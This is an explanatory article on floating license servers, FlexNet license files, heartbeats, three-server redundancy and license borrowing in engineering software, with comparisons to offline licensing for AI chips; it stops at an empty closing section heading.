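# Floating license servers, dongles and license borrowing in engineering software, and what they teach about licensing AI chips offline

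## How floating licenses work

A floating license, which some vendors call a concurrent license, lets anyone on a network run a program, up to a fixed number of users at once. Makers of expensive engineering software have sold their products this way since the late 1980s. These products include programs for designing computer chips (electronic design automation, or EDA), drawing parts, and simulating how those parts bend or heat up. To enforce the limit, the customer runs a license server, a machine on the customer's own network that counts the licenses and hands them out.

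Suppose 200 engineers at a firm each need a circuit simulator for about an hour a day. Over an eight-hour day, an average of 25 copies run at once, and the number might seldom exceed 40. Buying 200 copies would waste money, and tying 40 copies to particular desks would make engineers wait for those desks. So the firm buys 40 floating licenses, and any engineer can start the simulator at any desk until 40 copies are running. The next engineer who tries gets an error message and has to wait.

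The vendor sells fewer licenses this way, but it gets a limit it can enforce without manual counts. In SourceForge's *Q&A with Reprise Software on License Management*, Matt Christiano, who created the best-known licensing system, FLEXlm, says license management pays off most where each seat is worth a lot, because unauthorized overuse then costs a lot. He lists engineering and design first among his examples, which also include oil and gas exploration and film effects.

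### Locked or floating, counted or uncounted

The older and simpler alternative is a node-locked license, which lets a program run on only one machine. The vendor ties the license to the machine's hostid, an identifier such as the address of its network card. The program doesn't run on a machine with a different hostid.

Flexera's *FlexNet Publisher 2023 R2 (11.19.4) License Administration Guide* (2023), the manual for the current descendant of FLEXlm, describes an uncounted license as one that permits unlimited use on the machines it covers. It needs no license server, because the program reads a file on its own disk, checks that the hostid matches the machine and starts. A counted license limits how many copies can run at once, so the customer must run a server to count them.

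Floating licenses are counted and the simplest node-locked licenses are not, but vendors mix the two types as they like. One example in the guide allows three copies on a single machine, which must then run both the license server and the program. Another allows unlimited use on two named machines and two more copies anywhere else on the network. According to *License File Contents*, a page from an old FLEXlm FAQ, the usual demo license is uncounted and has the pseudo-hostid DEMO, which matches every machine, so only its expiry date limits its use.

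A machine can check a hostid or an expiry date on its own, but it can't count the copies of a program running across a network. Deciding whether a 41st copy may start requires a count of the other 40, which may be running on other machines. Floating licenses therefore need a server to keep the count, and a program cut off from that server can't check whether a license is free. Programs with node-locked licenses don't have this problem.

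### From FLEXlm to FlexNet Publisher

Work on FLEXlm began in February 1988, according to a blog post by Christiano quoted in JTB World's *FLEXlm is now 20 years old* (2008). The first version came out the same year. Macrovision's official version history, *FLEXnet Licensing Versions*, describes version 1.5, from February 1990, as the first that many people used.

GLOBEtrotter Software and Highland Software, two Silicon Valley companies, brought FLEXlm to market. The usual account is that they developed it jointly. In *Re: SUMMARY: FLEXlm book reference wanted*, a message in an archive for administrators of Sun computers, Hosain (1994) said instead that GLOBEtrotter wrote the program, sold Highland the exclusive marketing rights, and had just regained them in a legal settlement. This is one person's recollection, but it fits with Christiano's claim to have started the work.

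The names changed several times after that, and anyone who reads manuals or court papers in this field will see all of them. In March 2000 Macrovision, a copy-protection company, signed a letter of intent to buy GLOBEtrotter for 11.2 million of its own shares (Hong 2000, *Macrovision Buys Globetrotter*). In 2008 a private equity firm, Thoma Cressey Bravo, bought Macrovision's software business for about $200 million and set it up as a separate company, Acresso Software (2008). The vendor's own history, Revenera's *What is FlexLM?*, lists this sale as a rebranding. Acresso became Flexera Software in 2009, and the product became FlexNet Publisher. Flexera has sold it through its Revenera division since 2020, though many engineers still call it FLEXlm.

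It has remained the standard product under all these names. According to Macrovision's *FLEXlm End User Guide* (2004), over 2,000 software vendors used it. Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software, uses FlexNet for every product it licenses. The vendor, Revenera, is still updating the system. Its *License Models* (2026), from the March 2026 manual, lists the same choice of floating, node-locked, counted and uncounted licenses.

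FlexNet's closest rival, the Reprise License Manager (RLM), also comes from Christiano, who founded Reprise Software in 2006 to sell it. The company says it now has more than 600 software vendors as customers. LM-X License Manager and the products of Wibu-Systems compete in the same market. Christiano lists the basic elements of an RLM license as a version, a count, an expiration date and a hostid. A FlexNet license contains the same elements, so someone who understands one system can make sense of the other.

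### Reading a license file

The vendor normally delivers a FlexNet license as a short text file. (Some vendors put the same terms in trusted storage instead, a protected local record of license rights that is tied to one machine.) Here is a file from an imaginary vendor, Acme, to a customer who has bought a simulator and a layout tool:

```
SERVER licsrv1 00a1b2c3d4e5 27000
VENDOR acmed
FEATURE simulate acmed 3.0 31-dec-2027 10 SIGN="5C1E..."
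INCREMENT layout acmed 3.0 31-dec-2027 4 SIGN="A07B..."
INCREMENT layout acmed 3.0 31-dec-2027 2 SIGN="19F3..."
```

The SERVER line gives the license server's network name (licsrv1), its hostid (the 12-digit number), and its port (27000), the numbered channel on which it accepts connections.

The VENDOR line names the vendor daemon, a background program on the license server that grants and reclaims that vendor's licenses. Acme built this one and named it acmed. The customer can also add to this line the folder that contains the daemon and the location of an options file, which is described below.

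The remaining lines list the features the customer paid for. A feature is any function that the vendor licenses separately, so Acme can sell the simulator without the layout tool. The version follows the daemon's name. *License File Contents* explains that this is the latest version the license covers, so only releases up to 3.0 will run. The next two fields are the expiry date, which a vendor may replace with the word "permanent", and the number of licenses, which is ten for the simulator.

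FEATURE and INCREMENT lines look alike, but the daemon counts them differently. It counts only the first FEATURE line for a given feature, whereas each INCREMENT line adds to the total. This customer bought four layout licenses and later two more, and now has six.

Vendors can attach further terms, some of which allow more copies to run than the customer has licenses. The DUP_GROUP keyword lets the same person open the program several times on the same machine while using only one license. The OVERDRAFT keyword allows a few users beyond the number the customer bought, so that people aren't locked out at busy times.

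### What the signature protects

Each line ends with a signature that the vendor computes from the line's contents and the hostid on the SERVER line, using its own secrets. If the customer changes the 10 to 100 or moves the expiry date, the signature no longer matches and the license stops working.

The signature on every counted line includes the server's hostid, so the customer also can't get ten more licenses by copying the file to a second server. Copying the file is harmless, and Flexera tells customers to copy it as often as they need. Pasting the same line in twice doesn't add licenses either. The FAQ covers several such tricks, and in each case the server ignores the duplicate.

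Some parts of the file are deliberately left unsigned. The customer may change the server's network name, the port and the path to the daemon, because these are local details that the vendor has no reason to care about. Intel's *SERVER, VENDOR, and USE_SERVER Lines*, from the documentation of a chip-design tool, likewise lists the host name as editable but not the hardware ID. Among the optional terms, the signature covers keywords in capitals but not those in lower case, so an administrator can use lower-case keywords for notes.

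License files from the 1990s carried a signature of 12 or 20 hexadecimal characters. GLOBEtrotter's *How FLEXlm Works* calculates that someone who could try four billion codes a minute would need about two billion minutes on average, or some 3,800 years, to guess a 64-bit signature. A 12-character signature has only 48 bits, so the same guesser could try every possible code in about seven weeks. The shorter codes were safe mainly because testing one in a real program could take a minute or more, as the same page points out, and that protection lasts only until someone finds a faster way to test them.

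When asked whether all this made FLEXlm unbreakable, GLOBEtrotter said no and added that it "does not claim that FLEXlm is tamper-proof."

A valid signature on a license file proves that the vendor agreed to the terms and that nobody has altered them since, but not that anyone is obeying them. The code that checks the signature runs on the customer's hardware, so a customer who can alter that code to skip the check doesn't need to forge a signature. The software compares the expiry date with a clock that the customer controls. The customer also reads the hostid off the machine and sends it to the vendor before the vendor signs the license. After that, the vendor relies on the machine to keep reporting its hostid correctly.

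A signature does little to help a vendor revoke a license, because a signed file stays valid until the date in it. FlexNet has a keyword, SUPERSEDE, that lets a new license line cancel older ones for the same feature, but the customer decides whether to install that line on the server. A customer with a permanent license can keep using it by never installing the replacement.

Vendors can also carelessly sign a license file for one customer that would work on anyone's server. Flexera warns about this for uncounted licenses that a server hands out with the hostid ANY, which matches every machine. The signature on such a license line isn't tied to the server's hostid. Flexera calls this an exploit risk and recommends using a counted license with a very large count instead.

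### One checkout, step by step

A checkout is the grant of one license from the pool to a running program. Suppose an engineer at Acme's customer starts the layout tool. The *FLEXlm End User Guide* breaks down what happens next into six steps:

1. Licensing code inside the layout tool finds the license file and takes from it the server's name and port.
2. The tool connects to the license manager on that server. This is a general-purpose process, by the name of lmgrd or, in newer installations, lmadmin, and the tool passes it the name of the daemon it needs.
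3. The license manager looks up the machine and port where acmed is listening and sends them back.
4. The tool connects to acmed directly and requests a layout license.
5. The daemon compares the request with the tally in its memory. If fewer than six layout licenses are out, it sends back a grant, and otherwise a denial.
6. The licensing code inside the tool lets the engineer carry on, or refuses.

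When the engineer closes the tool, the license goes back into the pool (called "check-in"), and the next person in line can use it.

The license manager only starts the vendor daemons, restarts them if they crash, and directs callers to the right one. The daemons do all the license counting. This division suits a firm that buys tools from several vendors, because one license manager can handle a separate daemon for each.

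The engineer's computer doesn't need its own copy of the license file. A setting such as 27000@licsrv1 is enough to find the server. Alternatively, a local license file can contain the line USE_SERVER, which makes the program skip the license terms and leave the whole check to the daemon. Administrators then have one file to keep up to date instead of hundreds, but a program on such a computer has no license terms to check if the server becomes unavailable.

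On a Sun workstation of the early 1990s, GLOBEtrotter measured a license checkout at about a fiftieth of a second. The checkout took about five messages and responses, each under 150 bytes. Checking out an uncounted license took half as long because the program didn't have to contact a server.

The daemon keeps the tally in memory, so if it stops, every user loses their license. The programs don't all halt immediately, though. They keep sending periodic messages, or heartbeats, and usually recover their licenses once the daemon is running again. If it stays down, what each program does depends on how its vendor wrote it. In the sixth step, the program itself has to enforce the refusal. The daemon can send a denial, but it can't stop a program that has been altered to ignore one.

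### Who controls which part

The vendor writes and signs the license terms and builds the vendor daemon. It also builds the program, including the licensing code inside it, so it decides what a user sees when a license is denied or the connection is lost. In theory, this gives the vendor a lot of control.

But the customer owns everything these pieces run on. The customer picks the server machine, installs the daemon, opens or blocks the network ports, and sets the clock. Through the options file, the customer's administrator can reserve licenses for a particular team, bar certain users, or hold some licenses back, but can't add to what the vendor has granted. The daemon writes an encrypted usage report only if the administrator has turned reporting on.

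None of the six steps above requires a message to leave the customer's network. The vendor doesn't learn that the engineer started the layout tool, and it couldn't have blocked the launch that morning. It made all its decisions when it signed the license file. The license server enforces the vendor's terms, but it runs on the customer's premises under the control of the customer's administrator.

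Vendors accept this partly because many customers want the limit to work. Christiano says in the SourceForge interview that end users rely on licensing software to keep them compliant. A large firm has no other practical way of knowing whether its engineers are running 40 copies or 60. Vendors who want more control can host the server themselves. Reprise sells a cloud service for this, and the first benefit Christiano mentions is "tighter control". But every checkout then depends on an internet connection, which some engineering sites don't have or won't allow.

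Even when a site has its own license server, people take laptops to customers, test ranges and ships, where they may not be able to reach it. FlexNet supports two main ways to use a license in these places. Borrowing means checking out a license for a set period, during which the program can run without contacting the server. A dongle is a small hardware device that must be attached for the licensed software to run, so the person carrying it can use the license away from the site.

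Researchers who work on AI chip policy face a similar problem. Under one proposal, offline licensing, an AI chip would work only while it holds an unused signed license, issued perhaps by the chip's maker or a regulator. The chip would check the license itself, without a network connection. If the chip is in a data center that its owner keeps off the internet, the issuer can't see it or send it a command, and there is no server for it to check with. The mechanism that lets the chip run or makes it stop therefore has to be on the chip already. An engineer's laptop with a borrowed license is in much the same position, because the vendor set the terms earlier and the laptop that has to apply them belongs to the engineer they are supposed to limit.

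## Heartbeats and redundant license servers

After a checkout, the program keeps its connection to the vendor daemon open and sends it heartbeats at regular intervals. Each heartbeat shows the daemon that the program is still running, and the daemon's reply shows the program that the license server is still reachable. Heartbeats start only after the first checkout, so a program that connects just to look up which licenses exist sends none. Flexera's *Heartbeat mechanism does not seem to be active after connection* explains that such a program's connection closes after two hours.

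By default, a FlexNet program sends a heartbeat every two minutes. If no reply arrives, it tries to reconnect once a minute, up to five times. Revenera lets vendors change these numbers, but neither interval can be shorter than 30 seconds.

### How the server gets a license back

In *Check-in in case of crash or force shut down*, a thread on the vendor's forum, a software developer, nihalkumar, asked how the server finds out that a program has crashed. The developer had switched automatic heartbeats off, yet whenever one copy of the program died, another could start at once. According to one reply, this is because a crash closes the program's connection to the server, which usually detects the closure immediately and returns the license to the pool. Heartbeats catch the rarer cases in which the connection doesn't close properly, for instance because someone has pulled out a network cable.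 According to another reply, the program exits after five unanswered heartbeats in a row, with the message "Lost License, cannot reconnect."

With the default settings, a program that loses the network closes within about seven minutes. The server keeps the license checked out for two hours after the last heartbeat, in case the program is still running.

A short network failure could therefore leave the customer with one fewer license available. Revenera's *Additional License Consumed on Client Reconnection Post Heartbeat Interval* explains how to reproduce the problem by starting a program, unplugging the network cable for two minutes and plugging it back in. The program opens a new connection and requests its license again. The server still has the old connection open, so it grants a second license. When the user closes the program, only one of the two goes back to the pool. A 2021 fix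 lets the server clear broken connections sooner, but each software vendor has to rebuild its daemon to use it.

Administrators can also reclaim licenses from people who leave a program open without using it. A TIMEOUT line in the options file sets how long the program may sit idle before the daemon takes back its license. This works only if the vendor has built the feature into the program. The vendor also sets a minimum idle time, 15 minutes by default, which the daemon applies if the administrator sets a shorter one. Revenera warns that a short timeout can take a license from someone who has only stepped away from the desk.

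According to Flexera, the daemon treats a program as inactive when the program's heartbeats stop arriving. A program that has lost its network connection therefore looks idle too. In one of Revenera's examples, the idle timeout is eight minutes and the timeout for lost connections is twelve. The server takes back a disconnected program's license after about nine minutes, because the shorter limit applies first.

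What happens when an idle user returns depends on the program. Abaqus/CAE, the modeling tool in the Abaqus simulation package, returns its licenses after a long idle period but stays open. If no license is free when the user comes back, a dialog box lets them try again, save the model or exit, according to Abaqus' *Saving model data from an inactive session*.

### What programs do when they lose contact

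Many engineering software vendors have written a gentler response than exiting after five failed attempts. MATLAB, a program for numerical computing, sends a heartbeat every ten minutes. According to MathWorks' *What happens to my MATLAB session if I suddenly lose my connection* (2010), a user who loses the server sees a warning that MATLAB will exit and that unsaved changes will be lost. The warning appears within ten minutes and then every two minutes, ten times in all. In fact, MATLAB stays open after the last warning but no longer works. If the computer drops off a VPN, MATLAB may freeze within ten minutes, and the user never gets the full series of warnings.

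Autodesk, the maker of AutoCAD, tells users to restart a product that has stopped because it lost its connection to the license server. Most of its products let users save first, according to Autodesk's *About Losing Your Connection to the License Server*. The company is more generous with its animation suite, which includes Maya. Autodesk's *Lost License Behavior* describes a recovery period of 120 minutes, during which the software tries to get its license back. Then a warning appears, and the user has ten more minutes before a final chance to save. If the software is rendering, the warning appears only after the job is done.

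When a running Abaqus simulation can't reach its license server, it goes into what Abaqus' *FLEXnet license server operation* calls "suspended animation" and keeps trying to connect. By default it tries forever, but a customer can set a limit of 60 minutes or more.

Ansys products vary even within the company. Its optics program, Lumerical, works normally for 60 minutes while showing a countdown, and then becomes read-only, so the user can't edit or save. A simulation that is running at the time stops with a licensing error after several failed attempts to reconnect, Ansys says. Barnett (2024), in *What happens when you lose connection to an Ansys FlexNet License server*, tested several other Ansys programs in their 2022 R2 versions and found that these, too, kept working for up to about an hour. After that:

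| Program | What happens to the program | What happens to a running simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Becomes read-only | Pauses |
| Fluent | Becomes read-only | Pauses, and resumes once the server is back |
| Electronics | Stays usable | Pauses, and resumes once the server is back |
| Discovery | Becomes read-only without a warning | Pauses, but still appears to be running |
| Mechanical APDL | Closes | Ends |
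| SpaceClaim | Closes without saving | – |

SpaceClaim users can still recover most of their work if they have turned on automatic backups, which by default run every ten minutes.

### Why a license behaves like a lease

If a program closes at the first missed heartbeat, a brief network fault can destroy days of computation. But a program that never closes is easy to abuse, because a customer could start it, disconnect the computer from the network, wait for the server to take the license back, and then start a second copy elsewhere on the same license.

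Pausing, as Abaqus does, works well for long calculations. The customer loses time but keeps the results so far, and the job does no computing without a license. Pausing works poorly for someone in the middle of drawing a part, because a paused program is as useless to them as a closed one until the server comes back. That is probably why the interactive programs tend to offer a grace period instead.

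Computer scientists have a general solution to this problem, which Gray and Cheriton worked out for shared files in *Leases* (1989). Workstations on a network keep local copies of files from a central server, and a copy goes out of date when someone else changes the original. The server therefore gives each workstation a lease, a promise that nobody will change the file for a set time without the workstation's agreement. If the workstation crashes or drops off the network, the server only has to wait for the lease to run out before it can safely accept a change.

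A floating license is much like a lease that each heartbeat renews. A program that loses contact must stop before the server gives its license to someone else, or the count will be wrong. FlexNet's defaults easily meet this condition, since the program closes within about seven minutes and the server waits two hours. Lumerical also meets it, running for one hour after losing contact while the server waits two or three. Disconnecting gains the customer nothing in these cases, because the disconnected copy still takes up a license on the server.

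Other combinations don't meet it. Autodesk's animation tools can run for 120 minutes after losing their connection to the server, then for as long as a render takes, and then for another ten minutes. If the server used FlexNet's two-hour timeout, it could give the license to a second user while the first was still working. An administrator could cause a bigger overlap by setting a 15-minute idle timeout for a program with an hour's grace. After a disconnection, two people could then use one license for up to 45 minutes.

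A long server timeout also has a drawback, because nobody can use a disconnected program's license until the timeout ends. Gray and Cheriton favor short leases for this reason. Revenera suggests setting the timeout to two heartbeat intervals, plus the time for all the reconnection attempts, plus one minute for safety. With the default heartbeat settings this comes to ten minutes, so the standard two hours is twelve times as long as it needs to be.

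Gray and Cheriton limit their guarantee to "non-Byzantine" failures, in which machines may crash and messages may be lost, but no machine violates the protocol. This is usually a safe assumption about the workstations that use a file server, but software vendors can't make it about license holders, who may have a reason to keep running the software after the license lapses. The same would be true of someone holding an AI chip with an expiring license.

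### Three servers acting as one

Grace periods help with short interruptions, but a license server that fails for a day can leave a whole engineering department idle. FlexNet's remedy is the triad, a set of three license servers that act as one. The vendor signs a single license file that names all three:

```
SERVER licsrv1 00a1b2c3d4e5 27000 PRIMARY_IS_MASTER HEARTBEAT_INTERVAL=20
SERVER licsrv2 00a1b2c3d4f6 27000
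SERVER licsrv3 00a1b2c3d507 27000
```

The order of the lines makes licsrv1 the primary, licsrv2 the secondary and licsrv3 the tertiary server. The signature on each license covers all three hostids, but the customer may change the two settings at the end of the first line.

The administrator copies the file to all three machines and starts them in order. Each server reads the file and tries to contact the other two. Revenera's *Overview of Three-Server Redundancy* explains that no server grants a license until at least two are running and in contact, which is called a quorum. One server then becomes the master, which grants all the licenses and keeps the logs, while the others stand by and exchange heartbeats with it.

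If the primary fails, the secondary takes over as master with the full pool of licenses. Programs connected to the primary lose their connection and have to reconnect to the secondary, according to Revenera's *Comparing Redundant Server Setup With Three Independent Servers*. Users waiting in a queue for a license lose their place because their requests stay with the failed machine, as Revenera's *Queued Licenses Are Not Transferred to Secondary Server* explains. The logs also stay there, and the new master starts writing its own, so a record of one day's use may end up split between two machines.

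When the primary server comes back, it becomes the master again if PRIMARY_IS_MASTER is set. Otherwise, the secondary remains the master until it fails.

The tertiary server never becomes master. It would need to take over only if both the primary and the secondary had failed, and one server alone is not a quorum. Its only role is to complete the quorum of two when either of the others is down.

### Why two out of three

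Revenera's *Three Server Requirement for a Redundant Server Configuration* explains why a working server shuts down when it can't reach the others. FlexNet has to keep the license count right in a "hostile environment", where dishonest users cut the links between the license servers but leave the links to their own programs working.

Suppose a firm buys 30 licenses and puts its three servers in three buildings. If each server could run alone, the firm could cut the cables between the buildings, and each server would become master and grant 30 licenses, giving the firm 90 for the price of 30. The two-of-three rule prevents this. If all the links are cut, no server has a quorum, so none grants licenses. If two servers stay connected, only that pair grants the 30 licenses. Two groups can never both have a quorum, because there are only three servers. The rule works equally well when the links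 fail by accident, since it doesn't depend on why the servers lost contact.

For the same reason, two servers would be less reliable than one. A majority of two is two, so the pair would fail if either server did. Four servers would need three in contact, so they could survive only one failure, the same as three servers. Revenera supports only sets of three, the smallest number that gives any protection.

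### How a slow network stops healthy servers

A server in a triad can't tell a dead partner from a slow one. All it can detect is that no heartbeat has arrived, so it has to wait for a while and then act as if the partner had failed. The wait depends on the HEARTBEAT_INTERVAL setting, in seconds:

timeout = (3 × seconds) + (seconds − 1)

The default of 20 gives 60 + 19 = 79 seconds. According to Revenera, the maximum setting is 30, which gives 90 + 29 = 119 seconds.

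The vendor's documents disagree on this maximum. Revenera's *Using Other Capabilities with Three-Server Redundancy* allows settings from 0 to 120, which would mean a timeout of up to 479 seconds. The support article gives a range of 0 to 120 for the timeout and 0 to 30 for the setting. That version makes more sense, because a setting of 30 gives a timeout of just under 120 seconds. But Abaqus' *Redundant FLEXnet license server configurations* tells administrators to use 60, for which the formula gives 239 seconds.

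A server that receives no heartbeat from either partner before the timeout shuts down its vendor daemon and can no longer grant licenses. This is the right response when the network has split, but heavy traffic can also trigger it. If traffic delays the heartbeats between all three servers past the timeout, the whole triad stops even though every machine is working. Revenera has no official limit for the delay between servers and advises customers with busy networks to choose the highest timeout setting. The secondary then waits longer before taking over when the primary fails, but this should be bearable because most programs keep trying to reconnect for longer than two minutes.

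An overloaded server can have the same effect. In Revenera's *Redundant Server Failures*, a customer describes a triad that had occasionally lost its quorum for years. The customer had measured almost everything, and only the backlog of connections waiting for the server rose with the failures. Revenera's suggestions included better hardware, fewer licenses per triad and a lower cap on connections.

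Power-saving settings can stop a license server, with or without a triad. The license manager and the vendor daemon on each machine also exchange heartbeats, with a limit of 300 seconds. If the machine sleeps for longer than that, the daemon may shut itself down on waking, according to Revenera's *Best Practice Guide for Client and Server Communication FNP*.

Some software vendors have responded with strict conditions. Autodesk's *Redundant License Server Model* requires all three servers to be on the same subnet (a single local section of a network) and rules out slow or erratic connections. Ansys' *Setting Up Redundant (Triad) Servers* labels the triad "not recommended", and Ansys prefers separate servers.

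### Separate servers as the alternative

A customer can split its licenses among several independent servers, and the vendor signs a different license file for each one. Flexera gives the example of a firm with five licenses on a server in Chicago and five on another in Tokyo. Programs in the United States try Chicago first and then Tokyo, and programs in Japan do the opposite. The servers don't need a quorum, so each keeps working if the link between them fails. The firm can't gain extra licenses by cutting that link, because each server can issue only its own five.

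The drawback is that when a server fails, its share of the licenses becomes unavailable. The split can also cause refusals when every server is working. By default, a program that has checked out one license must get all its others from the same server. An engineer who got a simulator license from the Chicago server may therefore be refused an add-on, even though the Tokyo server has one available.

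An example shows how the two arrangements compare. Suppose a firm has 30 licenses and three servers, each of which works 99% of the time, and that the servers fail independently of each other. All three work for 0.99³ of the time, or 97.03%. Exactly two work for 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or 2.94%. The firm can run the servers as a triad with 30 licenses or as three separate servers with ten each:

| Servers working | Share of the time | Licenses from the triad | Licenses from separate servers |
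|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.0299% | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 2.9403% | 30 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.0297% | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 |

All 30 licenses are available 99.97% of the time with the triad, but only 97.03% of the time with the separate servers. However, no licenses are available 0.0298% of the time with the triad, against 0.0001% with the separate servers, so a complete stop is about 300 times more likely with the triad. Over a year, the triad would be down for about 2.6 hours, while all three separate servers would be down at once for about half a minute. A single server with all 30 licenses would be down for 88 hours.

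The better choice depends on how many licenses the firm needs at once. If it seldom uses more than 20, the triad has no advantage, because the separate servers also provide at least 20 licenses 99.97% of the time. If all 30 are usually in use, the separate servers would leave some engineers without a license for about 260 hours a year.

The triad's figure also assumes that someone repairs a failed server promptly. Once one machine is down, the triad fails if either of the other two does, so it is about twice as likely to fail as a single server. Users still have all their licenses after the first failure and may not notice it, so the administrator has to watch for it.

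The biggest weakness of these figures is the assumption that servers fail independently. Three machines in one room share a power supply and a network. If a shared fault stops all three for 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, the triad serves no licenses for 0.13% of the time and the separate servers for 0.10%. The triad's downtime is then only 1.3 times that of the separate servers, down from 300 times. The shared fault causes about three quarters of the triad's downtime and nearly all of the separate servers'.

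Moving the servers to different sites removes most of that risk for separate servers, as in the Chicago and Tokyo example. It helps a triad much less, because the servers then need reliable long-distance links to keep their quorum, and Autodesk's rule forbids the arrangement. Some shared causes of failure don't depend on location. If all three servers read the license file from one file server, they all fail when it does, which is why both Flexera and Ansys tell customers to keep a copy on each machine. The copies also carry the same expiry date, so if the customer forgets to renew, all three servers stop on the same day.

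## Borrowing a license for offline use

The grace period after a program loses contact with its license server seldom lasts more than an hour or two. An engineer taking a laptop to sea for two weeks can instead borrow a license from the server before leaving.

### From the license file to the laptop

The vendor has to permit borrowing by adding the keyword BORROW to a feature's license line. MathWorks' *Borrow Licenses*, from the 2026 documentation for MATLAB, tells customers to ask for this, after which they download a new license file. Acme's line for its layout tool might look like this:

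```
INCREMENT layout acmed 3.0 31-dec-2027 4 BORROW=720 SIGN="B83D..."
```

The number is the longest loan in hours, so 720 allows 30 days. The signature covers this number, so the customer can't raise it.

Flexera describes the rest of the procedure in its 2023 guide. Say it is Monday, August 16, 2027, and an engineer wants to use the layout tool offline until 1 p.m. on Friday:

1. While still on the office network, the engineer runs the command `lmborrow acmed 20-aug-2027 13:00`. This saves a setting on the laptop with Monday's date, the name of the vendor daemon and the end of the loan. Without a time, the loan lasts until the end of Friday.
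2. On the same day, and still connected, the engineer starts the layout tool. It checks out a license as usual and also writes a record of the loan on the laptop.
3. The engineer closes the tool and disconnects the laptop. The server keeps the license marked as taken, even though no heartbeats arrive.
4. Whenever the engineer opens the tool during the week, its licensing code finds the record on the laptop and lets it run.
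5. At 1 p.m. on Friday the record stops working, and the server returns the license to the pool.

Some programs offer a menu in place of the command, but the vendor has to build it.

Because the setting includes a date, an engineer who runs the command on Monday but first opens the tool on Tuesday borrows nothing, and may not notice until the laptop is offline. Opening the tool twice on Monday doesn't borrow a second license.

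It's also easy to borrow too much, because any borrowable Acme feature the engineer opens that day goes on loan too until they clear the setting. Revenera's *Clearing the Borrowed License Setting* suggests running `lmborrow -clear` before opening any feature whose license should stay in the office. The command doesn't affect existing loans. An engineer can also forget to borrow an add-on and find it missing at the test range. MATLAB's automatic mode helps with this by borrowing each product as the user spends some time on the kind of work they plan to do offline.

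The server's clock and the laptop's clock don't have to agree, according to Revenera's *License Borrowing with BORROW*. The server appears to run its own countdown. In an example status report from MathWorks, a license borrowed at 3:43 p.m. on December 9 has 807,316 of 807,360 seconds left, so the loan ends at 11:59 p.m. on December 18. The laptop has only its own clock. If that clock is an hour slow, the program can run for an hour after the server has made the license available to someone else. An hour hardly matters, but the laptop's user can set the clock back much further.

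### No way to recall a loan

Once the laptop is offline, nobody at the server can end the loan. Revenera's *Returning Borrowed License Early at the Server Side* explains that only the machine that borrowed a license can return it early, and only after reconnecting to the network. A user who tries to return it offline gets an error message, and the license remains borrowed.

Even with a connection, early return may not be possible. According to Revenera's *Returning a Borrowed License Early*, each software vendor decides whether to allow it. PTC, which makes the Creo design software, has users turn on a setting for early return before they borrow. If the vendor doesn't allow early return, an engineer who borrows a license for 30 days and comes back after three leaves colleagues unable to use it for the other 27.

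The engineer also can't extend a loan. Flexera's guide says that "the borrow period cannot be renewed until the period has expired." PTC's *License Borrowing*, a set of answers about its system-modeling tool, PTC Modeler, points out that a user can return a license before it expires and then borrow it again. This works for someone who visits the office every week or two, but it requires a connection, and a colleague might take the license in between. It doesn't help someone who stays away. If the limit is 30 days, an engineer on a 45-day sea trial loses the program for the last 15.

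When someone loses a laptop with a borrowed license, the server keeps counting the license as in use until the loan's end date. If the laptop disappears on the first day of a 30-day loan, the firm is one license short for a month, and whoever has the laptop may be able to use the program until then.

The same problem arises when the laptop still works but has lost its record of the borrowed license. PTC's *How to early return the borrowed license* covers Creo users who have reinstalled the operating system on the computer that borrowed the license. The return command then fails with the message "Not Currently Borrowed", while the server still lists the license as borrowed.

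Administrators have more power over ordinary checkouts, but it is limited. Revenera's *lmremove (in License File–Based Licensing)* describes a server-side command that frees one user's license. If that user's program is still running, it checks the license out again shortly afterward.

When a vendor delivers FlexNet licenses through trusted storage instead of a license file, an administrator may be able to reclaim the licenses of a lost or damaged computer. Revenera's *lmremove (in Trusted Storage–Based Licensing)* explains that the vendor sets the maximum percentage that can be reclaimed. The default is zero, so the customer can't reclaim any licenses unless the vendor raises it.

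In Revenera's example, an administrator can reclaim up to 10% of borrowed licenses. With 24 borrowed, that is 2.4, rounded to 2. The administrator reclaims one license from a lost computer, and then a second computer goes missing with two licenses on it. An attempt to reclaim both fails because only one reclaim remains. It succeeds after colleagues borrow two more licenses, which brings the total to 25. Ten percent of 25, minus the one already reclaimed, is 1.5, which rounds up to 2. That uses up the allowance, and the administrator has to send the vendor a request file to reset it.

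Reclaiming a license changes only the server's records, so the missing laptop can keep running the program until the loan ends. A dishonest customer could therefore gain extra copies by falsely reporting laptops as lost, which is probably why the vendor limits reclaims and requires customers to ask it to reset the limit.

We can compare these arrangements by their revocation delay, the longest time a user can keep running after the issuer decides to stop renewing. A laptop that has just borrowed a license for 30 days has a delay of 30 days, about 6,000 times the seven-minute default for a connected FlexNet program. Nothing can shorten the loan once the laptop has left, so whoever sets the maximum loan period also sets the delay. The same will be true of expiring licenses for disconnected AI chips.

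The vendor may have to wait even longer, because the customer's server can keep making loans until the license file expires, and a permanent license never expires. For loans from trusted storage, Revenera at least prevents a loan from outlasting the license on the server.

### How long vendors let a license go

The most common maximum borrowing period is thirty days. SOLIDWORKS's *Borrowing and Returning SolidNetWork Licenses* gives this figure for its design software, and so does Safe Software's *License Borrowing* for FME Form, which converts map and design data between formats. OriginLab's *How to disable or restrict borrowing of license?* gives the shortest default, for the graphing program Origin.

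| Product | Longest loan | Other terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATLAB | 30 days | Shortest loan is one day; not available on campus-wide licenses | MathWorks |
| Lumerical | 30 days | Windows only | Ansys |
| SOLIDWORKS | 30 days | Administrator can set a different limit; loan is valid for one user on one machine | SOLIDWORKS |
| FME Form | 30 days | User can return the license early | Safe Software |
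| PTC Modeler | 10 days | Shortest loan is five minutes | PTC |
| Origin | 7 days | Vendor will issue a new license file for up to a month | OriginLab |

The contract terms in Ansys' *License Borrowing* let customers borrow licenses on laptops for up to 30 days in a row and 90 days in total per year, as long as U.S. export laws don't prohibit the use. The BORROW keyword limits only the length of a single loan, so it can't enforce the yearly total. Unless Ansys has some other check, it relies on customers to track the total themselves.

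A vendor can change the maximum only by getting a new license file onto the customer's server. *New license file has "BORROW = 1"* (2026), a thread on PTC's customer forum, describes a customer who needed a new file after moving to a new server. The old file had BORROW=720. The new one had BORROW=1, which would allow a one-hour loan, but the customer could no longer borrow at all. Whether the change was a mistake or a policy, it took effect only because the customer had to replace the file.

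### What a loan costs the people who stay behind

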